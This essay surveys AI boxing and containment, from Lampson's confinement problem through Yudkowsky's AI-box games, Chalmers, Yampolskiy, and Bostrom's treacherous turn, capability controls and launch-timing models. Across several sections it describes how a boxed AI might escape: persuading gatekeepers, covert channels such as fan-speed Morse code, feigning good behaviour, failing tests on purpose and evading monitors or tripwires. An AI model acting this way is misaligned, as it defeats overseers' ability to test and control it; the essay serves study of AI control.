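# Bostrom's account of AI boxing and its likeness to researchers' containment proposals

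## What is AI boxing, and who proposed it before Bostrom's book?

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, is the practice of restricting the channels through which an artificial intelligence can affect, or learn about, the outside world. Most early writers on the subject had in mind a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system was far beyond any that existed when they wrote. They hoped that people could study it, or get useful work out of it, before having to decide whether to trust it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed boxing at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but he and others had already discussed the idea before then.

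For example, a laboratory might run a powerful AI on a computer with no network connection and no machinery attached. A staff member types a question, and the AI answers on a screen in at most 100 characters. The isolated computing environment in which the AI runs is called a sandbox. The AI is called an oracle because it acts on the world only by answering questions. The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether the AI ever gets access beyond the screen.

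The laboratory could make the arrangement safer by removing the screen, but the AI would then be useless. To be useful, its answers have to reach a person, and they can change what that person does next. Better engineering does not remove this difficulty because, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) notes, even an AI in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers.

Narrowing the channel helps. A 100-character message using only the 26 letters and a space can take 27<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, and is long enough to contain a plea, a bribe or a threat. A yes-or-no answer can take only two. But ten such answers can form 1,024 patterns, and even one matters a good deal if an important decision depends on it. Much of the writing on boxing before 2014 concerns how wide this channel should be and who should be at the other end.

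### Confinement in computer security

The engineering problem is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, considered a customer who has to give confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The owner might have written the program to secretly pass the data back. Lampson wanted to constrain a program so that it could send information to no program except its caller. He pointed out that a leak is worse than an ordinary bug because it generally leaves no sign, whereas a bug leaves wrong results as evidence.

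He then listed ways a confined program could leak data and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can leave information for another program to read. Legitimate channels are meant to carry information out, but a program can hide extra information in them. For example, the bill for a service has to go to the service's owner, and the amount charged could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For instance, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed.

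One of his storage channels requires only that the confined program can read files. Some operating systems do not let a program open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program can therefore open a file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. A partner program outside tries to open the same file for writing and records whether the attempt fails. With two more files serving as clocks, the confined program can send a stream of bits without writing anything.

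Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would stop all this. Lampson judged it quite impractical because almost any program needs the operating system, so he proposed weaker rules. Any program that the confined one calls must be confined or trusted. The customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, even if it has to slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity. Since enforcement could use a lot of resources, he also offered a less demanding alternative, which was to tolerate some leakage but limit its rate. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

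These ideas also apply to AI. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, traces the problem of containing AI back to Lampson's note. He gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel and a processor's cooling fan as an example of a covert one, since an AI could speed the fan up and slow it down to send Morse code.

Lampson's rule differs from AI boxing in one large way, which is that it exempts the caller. His customer wanted the program's answers and had no reason to fear them. A superintelligence, however, may escape most easily through the person who reads its answers. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made this argument in 1993. He imagined a prisoner confined to a house who could communicate only with captors who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought corresponded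 to about half a minute of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could offer helpful advice that happened to bring about release. He concluded that confinement was intrinsically impractical.

### Can a gatekeeper hold out?

Vinge's example of a prisoner relies on intuition, and many people had the opposite intuition, that a gatekeeper can always say no. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began testing this by role-play. He presented the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers, who keep the AI inside until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would simply convince them. The first speaker cannot imagine any words that would work, so the second offers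 to play the AI and pay $10 if the AI fails to get out.

In the AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. They talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays the agreed sum. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two tests, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. The only agreed rules for these tests were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He wrote a fuller protocol afterwards.

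Under that protocol, the AI player may lie and manipulate within the story but may not use real inducements, such as a side payment or a threat to the other player. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to break out. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and has final authority in any dispute about the rules.

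Another rule gives the AI player a large advantage by letting them decide the result of every test the gatekeeper runs within the story. For example, a gatekeeper who tests the AI's cure for cancer cannot declare that it killed the patients. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper sees when inspecting the AI's source code, because the protocol assumes an AI advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The gatekeeper can still ignore the results and refuse to release the AI.

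Yudkowsky went on to play five games in all. Bloom and Multicore record in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that he won many but not all of his games, as did Justin Corwin, who ran 26. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him, whereas Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. The web page *AI-Box Experiment* gives the score of Yudkowsky's five games as three wins for the AI player and two for the gatekeeper, though it has little sourcing for this tally.

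Nobody outside the games knows how the wins came about. The protocol lets the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more, and Yudkowsky has declined to explain his method. His reason was that anyone who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them, and people cannot reassure themselves this way if they do not know what happened.

However, the secrecy limits what the results can show. A single genuine win is a counterexample to the claim that no one could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper, so the results are some evidence against that claim, but they support little else. An outsider cannot tell whether the winning arguments were ones a real AI could use or ones that work only between two people who know they are playing, such as asking the gatekeeper to lose so that others take the danger seriously. The written rules exclude real-world considerations,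 and Yudkowsky says he voluntarily followed this restriction in the first two tests, but no one can check without transcripts.

The set-up also distorts the result in both directions. Release was probably easier because a gatekeeper who gave in to Yudkowsky in 2002 lost only $10 or $20, while a real one might be risking a catastrophe. On the other hand, a human played the AI, and a real AI might be more persuasive. The gatekeepers were not a random sample, since Yudkowsky adopted a policy of playing only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. A win for the gatekeeper does not show that a box is safe, because the rules excluded tricks and Trojan horses. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a reader of his page, suggested letting third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game,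 so that everyone could see how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky listed further variants that he had no time to run, including one in which the AI would have to persuade a committee of gatekeepers, either by majority or unanimously.

### Simulated worlds and oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers looked for a way to reduce the risk that an AI would persuade its gatekeeper to release it. An AI would find this harder if it did not know that anyone was outside. A blog post of October 2009, *the leakproof singularity*, reports a talk in which he gave four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets a person leave the simulation. Chalmers meant that the laws of the simulated world should allow no action that leads out of it.

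He developed the idea in print in 2010. Researchers would build human-level and somewhat more capable systems inside a virtual world, where the systems could act freely without affecting our world. The researchers would watch them in many different environments before considering whether to give them access to anything real. The term "leakproof" describes the ideal case, in which nothing would leak out.

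Chalmers then argued against his own ideal. A world from which no information escapes is of no use or interest, since people must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. The creators could also release the AI themselves. They will have some means of connecting it to the internet or to a physical body, and many of the benefits of having the AI depend on their doing so. An AI that can talk to its creators could argue for its release by describing the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save in the coming months. Even an AI that cannot talk to them, but has read human texts, could model its observers' psychology and behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

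Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out. The AI would have no conversations with people and no human texts, and its world would have as few quirks as possible from which it might infer that the world had designers. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. But he thought imperfect containment was still useful for early systems, which people might observe for a time without handing over control, and almost certainly safer than starting with AI in physical bodies.

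Chalmers suggested that after the observation period, people could leave systems with undesirable properties in isolation, or slow the simulation's clock while working on others. He was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because if its inhabitants were conscious this would be a form of genocide. If the systems seemed helpful, people might remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to physical processes and giving them access to their own code. This is an early sketch of staged release, in which each increase in access depends on the results of the previous stage. This approach is in tension with his own remark that a capable enough AI could behave well just to get out.

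In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) set out to make the scheme more precise. He defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", reviewed existing solutions and proposed his own protocol. The protocol centres on safe questions, which a human could answer unaided, given time, and whose possible answers look equally likely beforehand. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each needing about three years of work, and asks the AI which to try first. The AI replies with a single bit.

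Suppose exactly one of the two cures works. Trying it first yields a cure in three years and trying the other first takes six, so choosing by coin toss takes four and a half years on average. Compared with a coin toss, a truthful AI saves a year and a half and a lying one adds a year and a half, but humanity gets the same cure either way. A panel of experts would vet each question in advance, and the AI's one-bit answer would leave almost no room for a hidden message.

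Few questions are that simple. If both drugs worked and one had a harmful effect that appeared only after decades, the AI's choice of which to develop first could decide which one people took. Few questions worth asking a superintelligence would be likely to pass the test, and a user who kept getting good answers to trivial questions would be tempted to ask bigger ones. To guard against a corruptible gatekeeper, Yampolskiy wanted all supervision and maintenance to go through unintelligent programs that have no option to release the AI. Such programs cannot be bribed, but a clever adversary may find an input that the programmer did not foresee, and people still read the AI's answers.

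The protocol also sets levels of communication. According to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), higher levels restrict inputs and outputs more tightly, and operators should start at a high level of security and move down step by step. Chalmers had already imagined removing barriers after a period of observation, and Yampolskiy added the graded levels.

Yampolskiy acknowledged that AI boxing is hard to test. In Jeremy Hsu's 2012 report for NBC News, *Control dangerous AI before it controls us, one expert says*, he described a Catch-22 in which researchers need a superintelligence to fully test a box, but need a working box to build a superintelligence safely. He advised confining weaker systems first and updating the measures as the systems grew more capable. The measures in Hsu's report include running the AI in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside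 a real one), keeping it off the internet, slowing its processor and resetting it regularly. Yampolskiy also said in the report that Yudkowsky's test had not been conducted in the most scientific way. He claimed only that his own protocol might delay the harm, and in a later essay he hoped it would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

Bostrom entered this literature as an author a few months later, in June 2012, when the journal *Minds and Machines* published *Thinking inside the box*, a peer-reviewed paper he wrote with two other Oxford researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They observed that making a superintelligence safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, and asked whether a more limited system would be easier to control. They chose to examine the oracle, a system that only answers questions. Confinement would limit an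 oracle's usefulness less than that of a robot or a trading system, because answering questions may require no other contact with the world.

Bloom and Multicore list the methods discussed in this paper and Yampolskiy's. The simplest are to isolate the AI physically, with no control over any machinery, and to limit what passes between it and people. Another is to reset the AI's memory periodically so that it cannot spend months trying to persuade the same gatekeeper. This resembles Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. A virtual world between the AI and the real one might reveal hostile intentions where they could do no damage. Designers could also write the program in deliberately convoluted logic, or encrypt parts of it with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The last group of methods is meant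 to shape what the AI wants, which is not strictly boxing.

None of these closes the channel through which an oracle gives its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* cites the 2012 paper for ways an oracle might exploit that channel: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers that subtly alter the world until somebody lets the AI out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), is firmer, calling oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs and recommending extra layers of precaution. It also warns that people might come to depend on the oracle, a danger that involves no escape or deceit.

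## What did Bostrom propose, and what did he reject?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, two years after the paper on oracles. Boxing takes up only a few pages of the book. A chapter earlier, Bostrom describes a plan that many people find natural: keep a new AI in a sealed environment, watch it, and release it if it behaves well. He does this to show how the plan could fail, but a reader who remembers only the plan could mistake it for his recommendation.

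The plan responds to an argument with three premises. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. Its final goals might be almost anything, because high intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal. And almost any final goal gives a system reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals. Human bodies contain useful resources, and people depend on many more, so he concluded that humanity could easily become extinct.

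In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, gives the obvious reply on behalf of Bostrom's critics. Developers could put the AI in a box containing a simulated world, run it through realistic situations until satisfied that it posed no risk to human life, and only then let it out. Danaher calls this the "empirical testing" objection. In his reconstruction, the critics propose testing before release, and Bostrom argues against it.

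### The sandbox story

Bostrom thought that a serious AI project could overlook the flaw in this plan, and he told a story to show how. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints it. Over some years, AI systems come to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. They mostly work well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace these incidents to the AI's errors of judgement. Some people call for tighter oversight, and others for smarter systems that would make fewer mistakes. As development continues, the systems get smarter and accidents become rarer. People conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer.

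A group of researchers then makes progress towards general machine intelligence. They test a seed AI, an early system able to improve itself, in a sandbox. It behaves well, and they grow more confident in it as they gradually raise its intelligence.

By this point in Bostrom's story, anyone who still warns of disaster has little credibility because earlier alarms about robots have repeatedly proved false. Large industries and many scientific careers depend on the technology, and researchers who have worked towards this goal for most of a century will not stop just before they reach it. The project has adopted some safety rituals, which show that its members are responsible but do not slow them down much. After a few last adjustments, the AI's sandbox results are as good as they could be, so the researchers let it out and catastrophe follows.

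Everyone in Bostrom's story takes the evidence into account. The smarter systems were safer, because the early accidents came from incompetence, which greater intelligence reduces. But greater intelligence also makes a system with the wrong goals better at achieving them. Bostrom wrote that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." The researchers had a long record from dumb systems and applied it to smart ones.

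### Why an unfriendly AI would pass

Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a box is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". If both understand that their developers will release an AI that behaves well and shut down or alter one that does not, both will behave well. The friendly AI does so because it wants to help, while the unfriendly AI, whose goals would ruin its developers, does so because release gives it the best chance of achieving those goals. The unfriendly AI would show its real goals only once it was strong enough that human opposition no longer mattered.

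Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then stops without warning once it is strong enough. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes the passage on good behaviour in the box and describes the treacherous turn as the dominant view of how a superintelligence would behave.

The argument applies only to an AI that has goals reaching beyond the test, understands that it is being judged and that its release depends on the verdict, can sustain a pretence of good behaviour, and expects a better opportunity later. A system that lacks any of these has either no reason or no ability to fake good behaviour, so its test results may be quite informative. But a system could acquire all of them as it grew more capable, and its outward behaviour might not change at all.

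Suppose, for example, that the developers think there is a 30% chance that their AI is unfriendly, and that a friendly AI passes the test 99% of the time. If an unfriendly AI passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that their AI is unfriendly to about 8%. If an unfriendly AI also passes 99% of the time, the chance stays at 30% no matter how many times their AI passes.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to other safeguards. Developers might try to control the pace of an AI's growth by giving it intelligence tests or asking it to report its progress, but an AI that saw the danger of alarming them could fail the harder tests on purpose. Developers might also secretly monitor its code and internal workings, but a sufficiently smart AI would suspect this and adjust its thinking. Bostrom pointed out that a friendly AI might plan an escape too, since it could do harm by letting people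 shut it down or build an unfriendly rival. Neither an escape attempt nor good behaviour would therefore prove whether an AI was friendly.

He also warned against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its developers to give similar goals to its successor. It could then malfunction in some reassuring way and let them shut it down. The engineers who examined the failure would believe they had learned something valuable and would trust the next system more.

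In another of his examples, the AI does not deceive anyone at first. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money, so it does all three sincerely. Later, with the same goal, it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal more fully and reliably. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing in the early tests, because the AI had not yet thought of the electrodes.

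Danaher worried that this line of argument proves too much. He compared it with sceptical theism. Some atheists argue that much suffering appears to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that humans can't judge this, because God may have reasons they cannot understand. Bostrom seemed to Danaher to reject a similar inference, that an AI is probably benevolent if it appears to be. Both arguments assume that the being is far more intelligent than the people judging it.

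Danaher considered a milder reading, in which enough evidence would eventually satisfy Bostrom, but thought the text favoured the stronger one. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several proposals, doubts that developers will take it into account, and describes deceptions that could unfold over very long periods. He also holds that a threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention even if it is unlikely. Danaher argued that the strong reading either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity, because it stops people from learning from experience, or gives another reason to share his alarm.

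The comparison is fair for behavioural tests, but Bostrom's argument does not rule out other kinds of evidence. He objects to inferring an AI's goals from behaviour that it can choose with its judges in mind. A mathematical proof about the system's design, or a reliable account of how it acquired its goals, would not depend on its good behaviour. Neither existed for a superintelligence in 2014, so the practical conclusion was close to the one that troubled Danaher. Researchers have since tested the treacherous turn with formal models and experiments.

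### Four ways to limit an AI

In Chapter 9 of the book, Bostrom considers what developers could do instead. He starts from the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interest. An AI project has this problem twice. Its sponsors have to make sure that the developers do what they want, and the developers have to make sure that the AI does, which Bostrom calls the control problem. An employer can learn a good deal about an employee by watching, but the treacherous turn makes watching an AI much less useful.

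Bostrom divides the remaining methods into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. In a summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher notes that either would have to be in place before the AI became superintelligent, because people might not be able to control it afterwards. The four types of capability control are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

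Bostrom divides boxing into physical containment and limits on what the AI can communicate. Physical containment is fairly easy to apply, works with many designs and can be combined with other methods. But it has gaps that are easy to miss. For example, an AI with no transmitter might still generate radio signals by moving electrons around its circuits in particular patterns, so Bostrom suggests putting a metal mesh around the machine.

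The restrictions make the AI less useful, and even with good restrictions, a person still has to read its answers. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, quotes Bostrom on why he expected a boxed superintelligence to get out: "Human beings are not secure systems". The same worry was behind Yudkowsky's role-play games, though Bostrom's argument does not depend on their results.

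Incentive methods leave the AI more freedom but place it where cooperation serves its own goals. Bostrom compares this to a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation. She writes its purpose into its founding documents and appoints sympathetic directors, which is a form of motivation selection. If that fails, the foundation still has reason to obey the law, because the authorities could fine it or close it down. The same pressures could restrain an AI that lived among others of similar power, but not one with a decisive strategic advantage, since nobody could punish it.

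Developers could instead design an AI to want a reward that they control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes two refinements. The rewards could be cryptographic tokens, so that the AI could not simply make its own. Developers could also make the AI discount future rewards so steeply that a long-term plot would not be worth the immediate risk of detection. Both refinements work only if the developers gave the AI exactly the desire for rewards they intended, so incentive methods depend on some success at motivation selection. The AI would also have to trust the developers to keep providing the rewards.

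A stranger variant, which Bostrom calls anthropic capture, relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. If the AI thinks it quite likely that it is, and that the simulation's creators will reward good behaviour and punish bad, it might behave well even if there is no simulation. The threat takes no resources to maintain, but it works only if the AI takes the possibility seriously and guesses correctly what the simulators would want.

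Stunting means limiting the AI's intelligence or its information. Developers could run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or feed it data about only a single field, such as the petroleum industry. Bostrom thought it would be hard to judge how much to stunt an AI. An AI with too few limits might work out how to make itself more intelligent. A heavily stunted one would be safe, but it would be ordinary software, and another project could still build a dangerous AI.

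Limiting an AI's information has another weakness, because a highly intelligent AI can infer a great deal from a little. An AI that had read only about petroleum could still learn something about its makers from their choice of subject and how they wrote its code. For the same reason, Chalmers wanted his simulated world to contain as few quirks as possible.

A tripwire is a test, possibly hidden from the AI, that automatically shuts the system down if the AI crosses a set boundary. *Superintelligence 13* lists behaviour, ability and content as things a tripwire could check. A behavioural tripwire might be a honeypot, a tempting opportunity planted to expose an AI that tries to take it. In one of Bostrom's examples, the box contains an off switch disguised as an internet connection. An ability tripwire stops an AI that improves faster than expected, and a content tripwire checks the AI's internal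 states for suspicious material.

Tripwires are most useful during development, when a system might become dangerous before anyone notices. They do not depend on the AI's good will, and they can act faster than a committee. However, an AI that suspects a trap can avoid it, so a tripwire that never goes off, like a passed sandbox test, is weak evidence of safety. Much also depends on how people respond to an alarm. If they keep adjusting the system until the alarms stop, they may make it better at avoiding alarms.

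### What an oracle could offer

In Chapter 10, Bostrom considers which controls suit which kinds of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 15*, the reading group's guide to this chapter, lists genies and sovereigns as well as oracles. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue broad, long-term aims. Boxing works fully for an oracle, partly for some genies and not at all for a sovereign.

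An oracle also needs to understand less about what people want. If it answers only yes or no, its designers do not have to define what makes one true answer more helpful than another. They can try to give it modest goals, so that it does not, for example, take over the world's computers to become slightly more certain of its answers.

Bostrom suggested two ways to use an oracle that people do not trust. They could ask questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which anyone with a computer can multiply together. They could also build several oracles with slightly different code and information, ask each the same question, and show people the answer only if all of them agree. He regarded agreement as weak verification, because oracles with similar designs might share a fault, or each might work out what answer the others would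 give.

Bostrom also warned that an oracle could be dangerous without escaping. Even if it worked perfectly, it would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions, and that person might be corrupt or foolish. The oracle would answer anyway, whereas a sovereign with good values could refuse to help. Bostrom therefore declined to rank the oracle as the safest option, even though it allows more forms of control than the others.

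### A temporary aid

At the beginning of chapter 12, Bostrom described capability control, which includes all these methods, as "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He argued that unless people intend to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they will have to learn motivation selection. He discussed several approaches to it, including writing the AI's goals directly, limiting its ambitions, and giving it a procedure for working out what people would value on reflection. He did not think anyone yet knew how to do this reliably.

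"Temporary" refers mainly to the period before an AI becomes superintelligent. In an interview that Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reproduces, Bostrom says limits could be useful early in development. But he says people cannot expect to keep a superintelligence locked up "forever, or even for a short time", and advises shaping what it wants. On this view, a box can protect researchers while they work on an AI's motivation, and can help them catch mistakes in a system not yet clever enough to hide them.

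Bostrom wanted developers to test and contain an AI, but he rejected the conclusion that an AI is safe to release because it behaved well in the box. Chalmers had already noticed that a capable AI might behave well just to get out. Bostrom made this problem central and concluded that developers would need some other reason to trust the AI before releasing it.

### When should people launch?

The book leaves open how long people should spend looking for that reason. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) addresses the question from the point of view of people alive now. He begins with the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and reverse ageing, so delay also leads to deaths. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and rejects the more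 common comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, he supposes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

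The figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67%.

A limit of 97% means only that launching at any lower risk would be better than giving up superintelligence forever. It doesn't show that people should launch at such a risk, because they could usually wait while researchers made the launch safer. Bostrom adds the option of waiting in his next model. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, m<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and r the yearly rate at which the risk of a failed launch falls.

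Suppose the launch risk is now P, and consider waiting a little longer. During each year of waiting, a fraction m<sub>0</sub> of people die who would otherwise have had a 1 − P chance of a very long life. In exchange, the launch risk falls by about rP, and everyone has another year of ordinary life, which is worth m<sub>1</sub> when measured as a fraction of the long life to come. Waiting stops paying when the loss equals the gain:

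m<sub>0</sub>(1 − P) = rP + m<sub>1</sub>, which gives P = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

This agrees with the formula for the best launch date in the paper's Appendix A. Life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 and an m<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400. If r is 0.25, the launch risk falls by about 22% a year, and waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 8.8%. A risk of 40% takes six years to fall that far.

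During those six years, about 14% of the people alive at the start would die of ordinary causes. The wait is still worthwhile because it raises the average remaining life from 840 years to about 1,100. Waiting 20 years would reduce the launch risk to about 0.3%, but so many people would die in the meantime that the average would fall back to about 860.

The best length of time to wait depends on the speed of safety work in an unexpected way. These results come from the same formula, with a starting risk of 40%.

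| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 4.2 years |
| 10% | 19% | 7.2 years |
| 22% | 8.8% | 6.0 years |
| 63% | 2.4% | 2.8 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest delays before launch are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, researchers soon finish the useful part. But if the starting risk is extremely high and safety work makes almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

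Other assumptions change the dates moderately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the six-year wait becomes about six and a half years. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait becomes four and a half years. Even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at every level of risk. In the six-year example without discounting, such a future would raise the limit on risk only from 8.8% to 9.1%, because people who want to reach that future also want the launch to succeed.

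### Why pause at the end?

So far Bostrom has assumed that safety improves at a steady rate and that people can launch the AI at any time. He then separates the years before anyone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence) from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the system itself instead of only its weaker predecessors, run it in constrained environments, look for ways it fails and use it to help with safety research.

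Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of work that is still fast. Progress would then slow for several years as researchers ran out of easier problems, and eventually become very slow. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years just after the system exists, when a month of research is worth most. In some, it is even worth reaching AGI sooner to start this productive period earlier.

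This plan again relies on boxing, though only in a supporting role. One critic summarised it as building a superintelligence as soon as possible and keeping it in a box until it is safe. A very capable system would be running under restrictions during the pause, and Bostrom had warned in the interview on Hot Air that such restrictions might not hold even for a short time. But the basic model places all the danger from the AI itself at the moment of launch, so it leaves out the risk of escape during the pause. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is close, for example through new weapons or war, and doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause shortens its optimal length only slightly. A serious chance of escape would be another reason to keep the pause short, or to use a weaker system for the research.

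The paper also models safety tests. At the start of the pause, the developers consider the risk of catastrophe equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails its test 30% of the time. The average risk has fallen from 50% to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that such tests can separate "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible" but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

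The treacherous turn would undermine this arrangement. The model assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often, but Bostrom's unfriendly AI of 2014 passes because it is dangerous and clever. If every system passed equally often, the estimate would stay at 40% however many tests a system passed. The benefit of testing in the 2026 paper therefore depends on tests that a deceptive AI cannot reliably pass. The paper assumes that researchers will get better at designing tests as they make the system safer, but it does not show how they would defeat deliberate deception.

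### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom is much less confident about pauses in practice than in the model. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into military programmes. If computing hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends, leaving people less time to adapt. A pause meant to be brief could also become permanent, and the powers needed to enforce it worldwide could help create a totalitarian government.

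The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and it is unclear which company has it. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk that it would outlive its purpose or that officials would abuse it. An international ban would leave fewer ways to evade it but would need much stronger enforcement. He also suggests a more limited option, in which the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

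Bostrom concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One critic doubted this caveat would have much effect, and expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the phrase "swift to harbor" to support a vague sense that faster is better.

### Whose lives count?

The paper's most important assumption is that only people who already exist count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It gives no weight to the many generations that might never live if a launch went wrong. One critic compared the analysis to advice for someone who wants to stay alive and does not mind killing other people to do it. Others said that existing people care about their children doing well and humanity continuing, as well as the length and quality of their own lives. For people with these concerns, everyone dying at once is much worse than everyone dying at different times,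 even if the total number of years lost is the same.

Bostrom replied that he had stated the restriction to existing people in the title and that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that the assumption is closer to ordinary politics than his critics allowed, because governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. In the paper, he notes that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

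This defends the paper as a study of one moral view, but it does not answer the point that many existing people care about humanity's survival for its own sake. If they would give up some years of their own lives to protect it, a calculation that counts only their years of life does not accurately reflect what they want.

The 97% limit also drew the objection that few people would accept a gamble with a 97% chance of immediate death, however long they might live if they won. Bostrom accepts that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many, and his later models allow for this using estimates from health economics. In the launch-or-never case, his medium estimate lowers the limit only to about 93%, and his highest to about 90%, because the potential gain in lifespan is so large.

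Allowing for outcomes worse than death changes the result much more. Critics pointed out that the model treats every failure as a quick death, though a powerful AI, or people who controlled one, could keep others alive in misery or servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the limit would be about 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment.

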